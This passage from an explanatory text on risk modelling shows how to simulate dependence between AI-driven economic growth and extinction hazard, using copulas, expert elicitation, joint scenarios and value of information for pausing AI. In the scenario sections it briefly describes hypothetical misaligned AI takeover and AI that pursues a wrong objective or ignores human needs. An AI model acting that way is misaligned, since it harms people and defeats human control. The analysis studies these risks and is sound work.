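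A simulation with more than two inputs needs a correlation for every pair, and the correlations have to be consistent with one another. If an analyst sets ρ = 0.8 between growth and the hazard rate, and also between growth and gains in life expectancy, then ρ between the hazard rate and gains in life expectancy must be at least 0.28. Clemen and Reilly advise reassessing correlations that conflict. They also warn that correlations that are barely consistent can make the results look more precise than they are.

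### Reordering the draws

The statisticians Ronald Iman and W. J. Conover developed a way to link inputs without writing down a joint distribution. The computer draws the growth rates and hazard rates independently, then changes which growth rate is paired with which hazard rate. They developed the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (1980) and published it in a journal as *A distribution-free approach to inducing rank correlation among input variables* (1982). Their simulation of a waste store in bedded salt had related inputs, such as the properties of the nearby rock and the time before groundwater reached the waste.

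To pair the values, the computer builds a separate table of scores in which each column is a random shuffle of the numbers 1 to N, where N is the number of draws. It mixes the columns with the same weights as in the Gaussian copula, then rearranges the actual values in each column into the same order as the mixed scores. The table below shows this for five draws and a target correlation of 0.5, with growth rates of 2%, 6%, 9%, 13% and 18% and hazard rates of 0.2%, 0.5%, 1.1%, 1.4% and 1.9%.

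| Growth score | Second score | Mixed score (0.5 × growth score + 0.87 × second score) | Rank of mixed score | Growth rate | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.23 | 1 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 3 | 3.60 | 3 | 6% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 4 | 4.96 | 4 | 9% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 5 | 6.33 | 5 | 13% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 3.37 | 2 | 18% | 0.5% |

The first two columns have no rank correlation, and the final pairs have a rank correlation of 0.4. The final pairs contain every growth rate and hazard rate that the computer drew, so the marginal distributions are unchanged.

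The result misses the target of 0.5 because it uses only five draws. In Iman and Conover's tests, a target of 0.75 produced an average correlation of 0.724 with 15 draws and 0.743 with 100 draws, and the standard deviation across repetitions fell from 0.062 to 0.009. This accuracy comes partly from a correction for accidental correlation between the shuffled columns. In their waste-store example, with 15 inputs and 100 draws, the largest error among the 105 pairs was 0.036. The documentation for *cornode*, an R function that applies the method, still advises users to check the correlation they actually get.

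The correction also helps when the analyst wants no correlation, because independent draws always have some accidental correlation, and reordering can remove most of it.

*The multi-objective portfolio model for oil and gas exploration drilling projects selection* (2026) applies a copula to five probabilities that together give a drilling project's chance of success. These probabilities combine expert judgment with historical data, much as estimates of AI's growth gains and catastrophe risk would have to.

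An analyst who uses Iman and Conover's method still has to choose a copula. *Risk aggregation with empirical margins* (2015) points out that reordering transfers the scores' whole copula to the final sample, not only their rank correlation. An analyst who takes the ordering from another joint distribution gets that distribution's copula instead. Haas (1999) found in *On Modeling Correlated Random Variables in Risk Assessment* that most risk simulations of the time used Iman and Conover's method, and that the choice of algorithm can change the results substantially even when the correlation is the same.

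### Getting a correlation from experts

All these methods require a value for the correlation. No data series links the AI growth rate to the hazard rate, so the analyst has to ask people to estimate the correlation. Clemen and Reilly describe three ways to do this.

The most direct method is to ask an expert for the correlation, perhaps by showing them several scatterplots and asking which looks right. This suits people with statistical training.

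The analyst can also ask an expert on AI for a probability, for example: "Imagine two possible worlds that both use advanced AI. Growth is faster in world A than in world B. What is the chance that the hazard rate is also higher in A?" If the answer is p, then Kendall's rank correlation is 2p − 1. An answer of two-thirds gives a Kendall correlation of 0.33, which with a Gaussian copula corresponds to ρ = 0.5 and a Spearman correlation, the measure used so far, of 0.48.

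The remaining way is to ask experts what percentile of their hazard range they would expect if they learned that growth would be at the 90th percentile of their growth range. Dividing the answer's distance from 50 by the growth percentile's distance from 50 gives an estimate of the Spearman correlation, so an answer of 70 gives 20/40, or 0.5. Experts need to understand that their answer should normally be closer to 50 than the growth percentile is. An answer of 95 would imply a correlation above 1, which is impossible.

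All three questions are about one person's beliefs, so they capture the within-person link that comparing different people's forecasts leaves out.

In 1997, Clemen and Reilly tested the three methods on 58 business students, who estimated correlations between three pairs of financial returns. The true values were 0.95, 0.74 and 0.17. No method was clearly better, and the average error was about 0.25 for each. Students estimated the strongest correlation, between two American stock indices, at around 0.8 instead of 0.95. Clemen and Reilly recommend combining the methods, for example by turning a direct estimate into the probability it implies and asking whether the expert agrees.

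Errors could easily be larger for AI, because the students knew something about share prices and saw the distribution of each return before answering. Clemen and Reilly also note that the probability question is awkward for events that happen once, such as the extinction of a species. An expert can compare two companies or two patients much more easily than two alternative futures for humanity.

Whether an error of 0.25 matters depends on the decision. In Clemen and Reilly's example, the owner of a small airline is thinking of buying an aircraft. They changed the correlations among price, hours flown, capacity and operating cost by up to 0.25 in either direction. In half of the 76 combinations they tried, expected profit stayed within 7% of the original figure. The AI decision can be more sensitive. In the earlier example with γ = 2, ten years of AI use stopped being worthwhile once the correlation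 exceeded about 0.65. If an expert answers 0.5 and may be wrong by 0.25, the true correlation could be above or below that threshold.

### Do the most extreme growth worlds carry extreme danger?

Two joint distributions can have the same marginals and rank correlation but differ in how often extremes occur together. An analyst may think that a world where AI makes the economy grow by 50% or 100% a year, which is far outside experience, is also likely to be exceptionally dangerous. A correlation mostly reflects ordinary draws, so it doesn't determine how often extreme growth and extreme risk occur together.

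The upper tail dependence coefficient measures how strongly very high growth rates and very high hazard rates tend to occur together. It is based on the share of draws in the top 1% for growth that are also in the top 1% for hazard rate. The coefficient is the limit of that share as the cutoff shrinks from 1% toward zero. The lower coefficient is the same limit for the lowest growth rates and hazard rates. Both depend only on the copula.

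For the Gaussian copula, both tail dependence coefficients are zero at any ρ below 1. As growth rates become more extreme, the probability that the hazard rate is equally extreme therefore approaches zero.

The Student t copula takes its pattern from a bell curve with fatter tails. It has a second parameter, the degrees of freedom ν, and a smaller ν makes joint extremes more common. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives its coefficient, which is the same in both tails:

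2·t(−√((ν+1)(1−ρ)/(1+ρ))),

where t(x) is the probability that a Student t variable with ν+1 degrees of freedom falls below x. With ρ = 0.5 and ν = 4, the coefficient is about 0.25.

The Gumbel copula links the upper extremes more closely than the lower ones. Its formula is C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ)), where θ is at least 1 and θ = 1 means independence. The upper tail-dependence coefficient is 2 − 2^(1/θ), or 0.59 at θ = 2, and the lower one is zero.

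*Robust Estimation of Bivariate Tail Dependence Coefficient* (2014) notes that the Clayton copula has more dependence in the lower tail than in the upper tail. Its formula is C(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ). At θ = 2, the lower tail dependence coefficient is 0.71 and the upper one is zero.

The next table compares the copulas at the same overall strength, a Kendall correlation of 0.5. That requires ρ = 0.71 for the Gaussian and Student t copulas and θ = 2 for the other two. Each figure is the chance that the hazard rate is in its top group, given that growth is in its top group.

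| Copula | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Gaussian | 47% | 27% | 17% | 0 |
| Student t, ν = 4 | 52% | 43% | 41% | 40% |
| Gumbel | 62% | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Clayton | 25% | 3% | 0.3% | 0 |

Extremes can still be dependent in practice when the coefficient is zero, as *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* points out. In the Gaussian row, 27% of the fastest-growing 1% of worlds are also in the most dangerous 1%, compared with 1% under independence. The share keeps falling at higher thresholds, but slowly.

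Donnelly and Embrechts simulated 5,000 draws from each of two copulas with nearly the same correlation. Both numbers were more than three standard deviations above average in one draw from the Gaussian copula and in five from the Gumbel copula.

The mechanisms that might link growth and danger suggest different copulas. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, growth gains and danger are both low, but if it is powerful, the two might diverge because alignment could go well or badly. That pattern resembles the Clayton copula, which links low values most closely. If danger keeps rising with capability even at very high levels, the Gumbel copula fits better.

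Growiec and Prettner's claim that explosive growth requires an AI takeover doesn't fit either one neatly. Suppose takeover happens in 20% of possible worlds, the top 10% of growth rates and the top 10% of hazard rates all occur in those worlds, and growth and hazard are unrelated within them. Half of the top 10% of growth worlds are then in the top 10% for hazard, about as many as with the Gaussian or Student t copula. But only 5% of the top 1% of growth worlds are in the top 1% for hazard, close to the Clayton figure. An analyst should therefore compare copulas at the thresholds that matter for the decision, because the limit may describe futures too rare to affect it.

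### When the choice of copula changes the answer

In many simulations, the choice of copula barely affects expected welfare. With g and δ drawn from the uniform ranges, ten years of AI use and γ = 2, a Kendall correlation of 0.5 lowers expected welfare by 0.0085 with the Gaussian copula, 0.0081 with the Gumbel and 0.0090 with the Clayton. The Clayton effect is the largest because utility rises most steeply when growth is slow, and the Clayton copula links slow growth most closely to safety. Under log utility, the three results are even closer, because utility then rises linearly with the growth percentile.

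Uniform ranges have no extreme values, though. Suppose growth has a 99% chance of being 2% a year and a 1% chance of being 100%, and the hazard rate has a 99% chance of being 0.1% a year and a 1% chance of being 30%. With independent draws and log utility, ten years of AI use raises expected welfare from 6 to 6.176, and more than half of that gain comes from the 1% of worlds with 100% growth.

With the copulas in the table, dependence cuts the gain of 0.176 by 0.002 (Clayton), 0.024 (Gaussian), 0.039 (Student t) or 0.053 (Gumbel). Using the Gaussian copula when the Gumbel is right would therefore miss more than half of the loss. With γ = 2, the gain from AI use is 0.070, and the Gaussian and Gumbel copulas cut it by only 0.002 and 0.004. The reductions are smaller because utility is capped, so it matters less whether the worlds with explosive growth are also the dangerous ones.

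Tail dependence therefore matters most when the analyst allows for explosive growth and the planner values it highly. The same may be true if AI also lengthens lives.

### The Gaussian copula in credit markets

Financial firms learned about the Gaussian copula's weakness in the extremes through large losses. Before 2008, banks pooled loans and bonds into collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs, and sold them in slices. The riskiest slice took the first losses, and the safest lost money only if a large share of the loans defaulted. The value of each slice therefore depended heavily on how likely borrowers were to default together.

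In 2000, David Li published a way to model linked defaults with a copula. The version the industry adopted used a Gaussian copula with a single ρ for the link between every pair of borrowers. By the end of 2004, the three main rating agencies had built it into their methods. But companies tend to default in clusters during a crisis, and the Gaussian copula makes the most extreme defaults almost independent. After the 2008 crash, a Wired magazine article called Li's model "the formula that killed Wall Street".

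Donnelly and Embrechts reject that verdict. They argue that bad use of mathematics was only part of the cause, and that other causes included lenders who stopped checking borrowers because they could sell the loans. They also show that researchers had published the model's flaws before the crisis and that traders had direct evidence of them. Fitting the model to market prices gave a different ρ for each slice of a CDO, when it should have given the same ρ for all of them because the borrowers were the same. In May 2005, after rating agencies downgraded Ford and General Motors, some investors who had used the model to protect themselves found that their protection had added to their losses.

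An analyst of AI risk wouldn't get such warnings, because nobody trades the joint outcome of growth and extinction, so there is no market price to check the chosen ρ against. Donnelly and Embrechts advise using several models together, including some that allow for joint extremes. That advice matters more when the evidence is this thin. Running the same simulation with a Gaussian, a Gumbel and a Clayton copula takes little extra work and shows whether the result depends on joint extremes.

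### What a single ρ leaves out

A single correlation coefficient can describe only a link that runs in one direction, even when the tails don't matter. Clemen and Reilly point out that their approach can't represent a U-shaped relationship. Suppose that AI is most dangerous when either weak and easy to misuse or extremely powerful, and safest in between. If the hazard rate falls steadily as growth goes from its slowest to its median, then rises steadily to its former level, the rank correlation is exactly zero, although g determines δ completely. With the uniform ranges and γ = 2, expected welfare is about 0.003 higher than with independent draws, which is roughly a third the size of the Gaussian copula's effect in the comparison above and opposite in sign.

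A single ρ also doesn't represent uncertainty about the link itself. An analyst might think that growth and danger are equally likely to be unrelated (ρ = 0) or closely linked (ρ = 0.9). If the analyst uses a Gaussian copula with the average, ρ = 0.45, only 11% of the draws in the top 1% for growth are also in the top 1% for danger. If each draw instead uses one of the two values of ρ, chosen at random, the share is 28%. *Tails of correlation mixtures of elliptical copulas* (2009) proves that, in general, mixing different correlations produces more dependence in the tails than a fixed correlation with the same overall value. An analyst who is unsure about ρ should therefore draw it like any other uncertain input.

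With the Student t copula, the two numbers are dependent even when ρ = 0. At ρ = 0 and ν = 4, the tail dependence coefficient is still about 0.08, and by symmetry this applies to all four combinations of extremes, including very fast growth with a very low hazard rate. *The t copula with Multiple Parameters of Degrees of Freedom* (2007) shows that the coefficient for such opposite extremes is found by reversing the sign of ρ in the usual formula. At ρ = 0.5 it falls to about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for fast growth with a high hazard rate. Under log utility, fast and safe worlds supply much of AI's expected benefit, so an analyst should check how often they occur in the simulation.

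A copula also doesn't model causes. Donnelly and Embrechts criticise its use in credit markets because it couldn't show how a fall in house prices would affect defaults, and because it is static while markets change quickly. In the AI case, ρ doesn't show how the link would change if governments slowed the release of new systems or if alignment research succeeded. An analyst who thinks growth and danger rise together in some of those futures and move in opposite directions in others can't express that with one ρ, and has to describe the futures separately.

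## Drawing growth and risk from joint scenarios

An analyst can simulate what connects growth and risk, which a copula does not describe. The computer first draws the circumstances that affect both, such as how capable AI becomes, and then draws the AI growth rate, g, and the hazard rate, δ, from ranges that fit those circumstances. Each set of circumstances, with its ranges for g and δ, is a joint scenario. The analyst does not have to specify a correlation, because it follows from the scenarios and their probabilities.

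Economists already reason in joint scenarios, though without simulating them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, contrast aligned AI that speeds up growth with unaligned AI that risks extinction. Growiec (2024), in *Existential risk from transformative AI*, calls the technology a filter, beyond which civilisation either grows much faster or disappears. Jones told Stanford GSB Insights that it's possible neither the boom nor the catastrophe will happen. Together these give three scenarios (boom, catastrophe and neither), which are enough for a small simulation.

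### From causes to pairs of numbers

The method has four steps.

1. Choose the drivers, meaning the uncertain facts that affect both growth and danger. Two obvious ones are how capable AI becomes and how well it is aligned.
2. Assign odds to each combination of drivers.
3. Set a range for g and a range for δ within each combination.
4. For each draw, pick a combination according to its odds, then pick g and δ from its ranges.

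Growiec thinks that capable AI will probably arrive within one to four decades, but that adding computing power won't by itself solve alignment, which is a reason to keep the two drivers separate.

The odds and ranges below are invented for illustration. AI is equally likely to stay ordinary or become powerful, and powerful AI is aligned in 70% of cases. Alignment doesn't matter for ordinary AI here, because ordinary AI can do little harm.

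| Scenario | Odds | Average g (range) | Average δ (range) | Ratio of the averages, g/δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI stays ordinary | 50% | 2% (1–3%) | 0.05% (0–0.1%) | 40 |
| Powerful and aligned | 35% | 10% (4–16%) | 0.2% (0–0.4%) | 50 |
| Powerful and misaligned | 15% | 8% (2–14%) | 3% (0–6%) | 2.7 |

Suppose the computer generates the random numbers 0.62, 0.81, 0.25 and 0.60, each between 0 and 1. The first is above 0.5, so AI is powerful. The second is above 0.7, so the AI is misaligned. The third puts growth a quarter of the way up its range, at 5%, and the fourth puts the hazard rate at 3.6%.

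The last two random numbers are independent, so growth and risk are linked only through the drivers they share. An analyst who thinks some link remains within a scenario, for example because faster adoption is riskier even when AI is aligned, can use a copula to join the two numbers.

The correlation between g and δ across all three scenarios, computed from their averages alone, is +0.32. Powerful AI has higher growth and a higher average hazard rate than ordinary AI, which adds 1.83 to the covariance (with both rates in percentage points). Among powerful AIs, the misaligned one has lower growth and a higher hazard rate, which subtracts 0.59. Dividing the remaining 1.24 by the product of the standard deviations, 3.76 and 1.03, gives 0.32.

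Among the powerful-AI worlds alone, the correlation is −1. That figure exaggerates the relationship because it comes from only two points, which always lie on a straight line and so must have a correlation of 1 or −1. With draws from the full ranges, the correlation is still negative among powerful-AI worlds (−0.21) and positive overall (+0.22).

### Why one coefficient misses the reversal

A Gaussian copula with a positive ρ can't reproduce this pattern. It makes high hazard rates more likely as growth rises, so the correlation stays positive within any band of growth rates, including the band that contains only powerful AI. The same is true of Gumbel and Clayton copulas with positive dependence. By Sklar's theorem, some copula fits the three scenarios exactly, but it must allow the link between growth and hazard to change direction as growth rises.

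The table's last column uses the same growth rates and hazard rates, with the same probabilities, but pairs them with a Gaussian copula. The copula's ρ is about 0.54, which reproduces the overall correlation of 0.32.

| Growth rate | Share of draws | Average hazard rate, scenarios | Average hazard rate, Gaussian copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 0.05% | 0.24% |
| 8% | 15% | 3% | 0.51% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

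In the scenarios, the worlds with 8% growth are the dangerous ones and those with 10% growth are fairly safe. The copula reverses this, and about one draw in ten combines 10% growth with a 3% hazard rate, a pair that appears in no scenario.

The error has little effect on expected welfare. With γ = 2, ten years of AI use gives expected welfare of 6.078 in the scenarios, 6.080 with the copula and 6.086 with the hazard rates shuffled to be independent of growth. Not using AI gives 6. The copula comes close because welfare over ten years varies fairly smoothly with growth and hazard, so matching their overall correlation matches most of the covariance between survival and utility.

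The error becomes large when the answer depends on realized growth. In worlds with 8% growth, ten years of AI use yields 4.85 in the scenarios but 6.26 with the copula, compared with 6 from not using AI. An analyst using the copula would therefore take moderately fast growth as good news, when in the scenarios it is evidence of misalignment. With the full ranges, growth is much weaker evidence of misalignment, because both kinds of powerful AI can produce growth anywhere between 4% and 14%.

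The rank correlation between growth and risk doesn't help either. It is 0.81, because ordinary worlds make up half the draws and every powerful-AI world ranks above all of them on both measures. The correlation for the same draws is 0.32, and neither figure shows that growth and risk are negatively correlated in the most dangerous worlds.

### Growiec and Prettner's tree of outcomes

The fullest published catalogue of such futures is a decision tree by Growiec and Prettner. Transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within a chosen period with probability p1. If it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions with probability p2. If it takes over, it is misaligned from the start with probability p3. If it starts out aligned, the probability that it cannot correct its goals later is p4.

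| Outcome | Probability | Growth | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 1 − p1 | 1.75% | None |
| Transformative AI, people keep control | p1(1 − p2) | Faster, but no explosion | None |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | p1·p2·p3 | No benefit to people | Immediate in most calculations |
| Takeover by aligned AI that can't correct itself | p1·p2·(1 − p3)·p4 | 5–40% until disaster | Later |
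| Takeover by aligned AI that can correct itself | p1·p2·(1 − p3)·(1 − p4) | 5–40% | None |

Adding the two disastrous outcomes gives

p(doom) = p1·p2·p3 + p1·p2·(1 − p3)·p4.

Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of the four probabilities. They made up nine sets that roughly reproduce published estimates of p(doom), and they warn readers not to attribute the sets to the people who gave those estimates. The table below shows four of the sets. Its last three columns are calculated from their numbers. The correlation is between two yes-or-no outcomes, whether AI takes over and whether it causes doom. Takeover stands in for explosive growth because the tree allows explosive growth only after a takeover.

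| Label | p1, p2, p3, p4 | p(doom) | Chance of takeover | Share of takeovers that end well | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Radically Agnostic" | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 19% | 25% | 25% | 0.83 |
| "Machines of Loving Grace" | 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 20% | 30% | 35% | 0.75 |
| "Grok Will Know Better" | 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 15% | 80% | 81% | 0.21 |
| "Nothing Ever Changes" | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.38% | 2% | 81% | 0.43 |

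The first three sets imply similar chances of doom but very different links between growth and doom. Explosive growth and doom occur in nearly the same worlds if takeover is unlikely and usually ends badly, but explosive growth is a poor predictor of doom if takeover is likely and usually ends well. Growiec and Prettner similarly note that sets with the same p(doom) can have different consequences for growth and welfare. A simulation therefore needs all four probabilities, which a survey of p(doom) alone doesn't provide.

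The tree provides most of a joint distribution, but an analyst would have to complete it. Growiec and Prettner compare two futures at a time, one with AI and one without, and don't average welfare over the whole tree. They try growth rates from 5% to 40% without assigning them probabilities, and they list the absence of random growth among the model's limitations. They expect transformative AI under human control to raise growth, but their welfare calculations use 1.75% growth for every world without a takeover. An analyst would also have to add accidents and deliberate misuse, which the tree leaves out.

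Scenarios in the tree can differ in when extinction happens as well as how likely it is. A misaligned AI might ignore human needs from the start. It might also pursue a slightly wrong measure of human consumption, such as one that omits fresh water, and cause no harm until a new technology lets it stop supplying what the measure omits. Or it might stop working decades later, when people no longer know how to run the machines that feed them. A constant hazard rate doesn't distinguish these cases. For example, certain extinction in year 50 and a constant hazard rate of 2% a year both give an expected lifespan of 50 years, but the chance of surviving the first ten years is 100% in the first case and 82% in the second. A joint scenario can specify a date or a path for the danger instead of a single hazard rate δ.

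Growiec and Prettner calculate how long extinction, if certain, would have to be delayed for their planner to accept AI. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the delay is 42 years under log utility and 196 years at γ = 1.5. The 196-year figure partly reflects the very high value their calibration places on life.

An analyst who uses the tree also has to track what each probability is conditional on. Growiec and Prettner write that a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year even at the estimate of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts p(doom) below 0.01%. Their calculation sets p3 and p4 at 1% each but starts at the moment of takeover. In the matching set of probabilities, takeover has only a 0.5% chance, because p1 is 0.5 and p2 is 0.01. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up about 25% of consumption if takeover were certain, but only about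 0.14% after allowing for the 0.5% chance.

### Counting catastrophe twice

The growth rate in a scenario has to be conditional on humanity surviving, but published growth forecasts don't always assume survival. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, some economists gave existential risk from AI as a reason for extreme GDP outcomes, particularly if AI progress is rapid. If an analyst uses such a forecast as g and also applies a hazard rate, the simulation counts the catastrophe twice.

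If a forecaster reports average consumption and counts it as zero after extinction, the average after T years is exp(gT)·exp(−δT), the same as under growth at the rate g − δ. The forecaster therefore reports 5% growth for the misaligned scenario instead of 8%, because the 3% hazard rate has already been subtracted.

Double counting makes AI look worse and also hides the positive dependence between growth and risk. The covariance of g − δ with δ equals the covariance of g with δ minus the variance of δ. In the three-scenario example, the covariance falls from 1.24 to 1.24 − 1.07 = 0.17, and the correlation falls from +0.32 to +0.05. An analyst could conclude that growth and risk are nearly unrelated only because the growth figures were already net of the risk.

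Forecasts of medians are less distorted. If a forecaster sees a 5% chance of an economic wipe-out, their reported median is about the 47th percentile of growth among the surviving futures. Low percentiles are more distorted, since the reported 10th percentile is only about the 5th among those futures. Asking forecasters for growth "provided no catastrophe occurs" avoids the problem. Some studies already condition on survival by construction. For example, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) leaves catastrophic risks out of its model, so an analyst can read its growth paths as conditional on survival.

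A similar error arises when the model already contains a formula that makes the hazard rate depend on growth, like those of Trammell and Aschenbrenner. Suppose an analyst multiplies the misaligned scenario's 3% hazard rate by four because its 8% growth is four times that of the ordinary scenario. The hazard rate becomes 12%, and the chance of surviving ten years falls from 74% to 30%. But the 3% already described a world with 8% growth. The scenario should instead set the constant in the formula. With δ = k·g, the averages imply that k is 0.025 if AI stays ordinary, 0.02 if it is powerful and aligned, and 0.375 if it is powerful and misaligned. The formula then gives the hazard rate for each draw from its scenario and growth rate.

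### Futures that a short list leaves out

Three scenarios can't cover the range of published opinion. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports forecasts in which AI adds between 0.1% and 30% to yearly growth over the next decade. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts five published accounts of AI's future into growth rates. One uses Acemoglu's boost of about 0.12% a year, and another uses Aschenbrenner's suggestion that growth could reach 30% a year by the end of the decade.

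Leaving out scenarios with very high growth can change the result considerably. Suppose the analyst moves five percentage points of probability from the powerful and aligned scenario to a new one with 30% growth and the same 0.2% hazard rate. The expected gain from ten years of AI use rises by 41% under log utility and by 20% with γ = 2. Adding a scenario that combined explosive growth with extreme danger would instead lower the expected gain.

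Surveys can also cut off the tails. Karger and colleagues fitted a distribution to each person's forecasts and pooled the results, but capped growth at 10% so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate, though some AI experts had forecast growth well above the cap. An analyst who used the pooled distribution for the rapid scenario would exclude every growth rate that Growiec and Prettner expect after a takeover.

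Replacing the range of values within a scenario with their average causes a separate problem. Suppose the hazard rate under misaligned AI is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5.5%. The average rate of 3% implies a 22% chance of surviving 50 years, but the average of the two survival chances is 42%, because survival remains likely in the milder case. Over ten years the gap is small, with 74% from the average rate and 76% from averaging the survival chances. Averaging growth rates has the opposite effect when γ is above 1. It overstates expected utility because it hides the slow-growth worlds, where utility is most sensitive to growth.

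Rare scenarios also need enough draws. In a run of 10,000 draws, a scenario with a 0.1% probability would appear about ten times, too few to represent its range of outcomes. The usual solution is to draw the same large number of times from every scenario, average welfare within each, and weight the averages by the scenarios' probabilities.

### Scenarios and copulas compared

Weighting the averages afterwards also makes the result easier to inspect. In the three-scenario example with γ = 2, ten years of AI use gives average welfare of 6.15 if AI stays ordinary, 6.50 if it is powerful and aligned, and 4.85 if it is powerful and misaligned. Readers can weight these figures by their own probabilities without rerunning the simulation. If the probability of ordinary AI stays at 50%, using AI for ten years is better than not using it as long as the probability of misaligned AI is below about 20%.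 Under log utility the threshold is about 28%. With a copula, readers who disagree about ρ have to rerun the simulation, and few people have a clear idea of what a ρ of 0.54 would mean for the future of AI.

The three-scenario example requires 14 numbers, consisting of two probabilities (the third follows from them) and the endpoints of six ranges, while a copula with two uniform ranges requires five. Most of the extra numbers are easier for an expert to estimate than a correlation, because the expert can consider one situation at a time, such as growth in a world of misaligned AI, whereas estimating a correlation requires comparing a whole set of possible worlds.

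Surveys already supply some of the numbers. Karger and colleagues asked economists for the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and for growth forecasts under each. The median growth forecast for the late 2040s under rapid progress was 3.5%, with a 10th percentile of 1.0% and a 90th of 7.0%. That range is far wider than the gap between the slow and rapid medians, so an analyst who used only the medians would leave out most of the uncertainty about growth. Karger and colleagues also checked that each person's probabilities added up to one and that their scenario forecasts were consistent with their overall forecast, and let anyone who failed a check revise their answers.

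The matching catastrophe forecasts cover slow and rapid AI progress but not moderate progress, which economists think is the most likely case, so the analyst would have to interpolate. The same panel has since forecast some of AI's benefits in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers GDP growth, life expectancy and deaths from disease at different levels of AI progress. For 2050, experts forecast 500,000 deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. An analyst who cares about longer lives could add such forecasts to each scenario as another column, without estimating how life expectancy correlates with the other variables.

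These surveys condition on how capable AI becomes but not on how well it is aligned. They therefore capture the effect of capability, which raises growth and risk together, but not the effect of alignment, which could move them in opposite directions. Until someone asks forecasters for growth and catastrophe risk under aligned and misaligned AI separately, analysts have to guess the numbers that determine the sign of the correlation among worlds with powerful AI.

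A scenario is also easier to dispute than a coefficient because it states a claim about the world in ordinary language, but it can still be poorly founded. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Wynne and Derr plotted American GDP per person to 2050, with one line for a benign singularity and another for extinction. They attached no odds and wrote that little evidence supports giving either much weight. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, objected that neither line came from a model, a regression or even a spreadsheet. Korinek and colleagues derive three growth scenarios from a detailed model, but they too decline to attach probabilities. Growth in their most extreme scenario reaches 15% a year by 2030. Either set of scenarios would need odds before a Monte Carlo run could use it, and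 the growth paths of Korinek and colleagues would also need hazard rates.

Analysts who disagree about the odds of the scenarios will also disagree about the correlation. Suppose two analysts accept the three scenarios and agree that AI has a 50% chance of staying ordinary, but one puts the chance that powerful AI would be misaligned at 10% and the other at 60%. Using the scenario averages, the correlation between g and δ is 0.24 for the first analyst and 0.53 for the second. Scenarios let them argue about alignment, on which there is at least some evidence, instead of about the two coefficients, as they would have to with a copula.

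## What dependence does to the case for pausing, stopping and safety spending

Governments can pause the use of AI, stop it or spend more on safety. A pause may reveal how fast growth would be and how high the hazard rate is. It may also give researchers time to lower the hazard rate, but it postpones any benefits AI would bring. Dependence between growth and danger changes the value of learning and the value of safety work, often in opposite directions, so it can weaken one argument for a pause while strengthening another.

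### Learning before deciding

The value of information is the gain in expected welfare from learning the true parameter values before choosing. A Monte Carlo run can calculate it with little extra work by averaging the welfare of the best option in each draw, then subtracting the expected welfare of the single option that is best on average across all draws.

In the earlier example, society chooses between ten years of AI use and none, with g at 2% or 18%, δ at 0.1% or 1.53%, and γ = 2. Using AI is better than stopping only when the hazard rate is low.

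| | Independent draws | High growth with high hazard | High growth with low hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible values of g/δ | 1.3, 12, 20, 180 | 12, 20 | 1.3, 180 |
| Expected welfare, deciding now | 6.014 | 6 | 6.036 |
| Expected welfare, learning first | 6.222 | 6.060 | 6.383 |
| Value of information | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.35 |

Information is valuable when a wrong decision would cause a large loss. If high growth always comes with high hazard, the benefit-cost ratio is 12 or 20. Using AI in the worse world then loses only 0.135 compared with stopping, and refusing it in the better world loses only 0.12. If high growth always comes with low hazard, the ratio is 1.3 or 180, and the same two mistakes lose 0.70 and 0.77.

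The pattern also holds if society can choose any number of years of AI use, not just ten or none. The value of information is then 0.22 with independent draws, 0.13 when high growth comes with high hazard and 0.31 when it comes with low hazard. Under log utility, with the choice again between ten years and none, the three values are 0.17, 0 and 0.34. The second value is zero because using AI is then better than stopping in both possible worlds, so no discovery would change the decision.

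In the extreme case, every draw has the same benefit-cost ratio. Suppose g is either 5% with a hazard rate of 0.5% or 15% with a hazard rate of 1.5%. Under log utility, the best policy in both worlds is to stop when consumption reaches 55 times today's level, which takes 80 years in the slow world and 27 in the fast one. A society can follow that rule by observing its own consumption, without knowing which world it is in.

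How close positive dependence comes to that case depends on how uncertain g and δ each are. The variance of log(g/δ) equals the variance of log g plus the variance of log δ, minus twice their covariance. If log g and log δ are equally uncertain, a correlation of 0.5 cuts the standard deviation of the log ratio by about 30%. But most analysts are much less sure of δ than of g. With the standard deviations used earlier, 0.5 for log g and 1.5 for log δ, a correlation of 0.32 lowers the standard deviation of the log ratio only from 1.58 to 1.42. Even a perfect correlation leaves it at 1.0, so learning about the hazard rate would still be very valuable.

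Dependence also affects what society can learn from growth alone, which is easier to observe than a small yearly chance of extinction. In the ten-year example with independent draws and γ = 2, learning g alone is worth 0.14, and fast growth is a reason to use AI. If high growth always comes with high hazard, learning g also reveals δ, and fast growth becomes a reason to stop. A government that wrongly assumed independence would treat an early boom as encouragement rather than a warning.

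### Waiting when harm is irreversible

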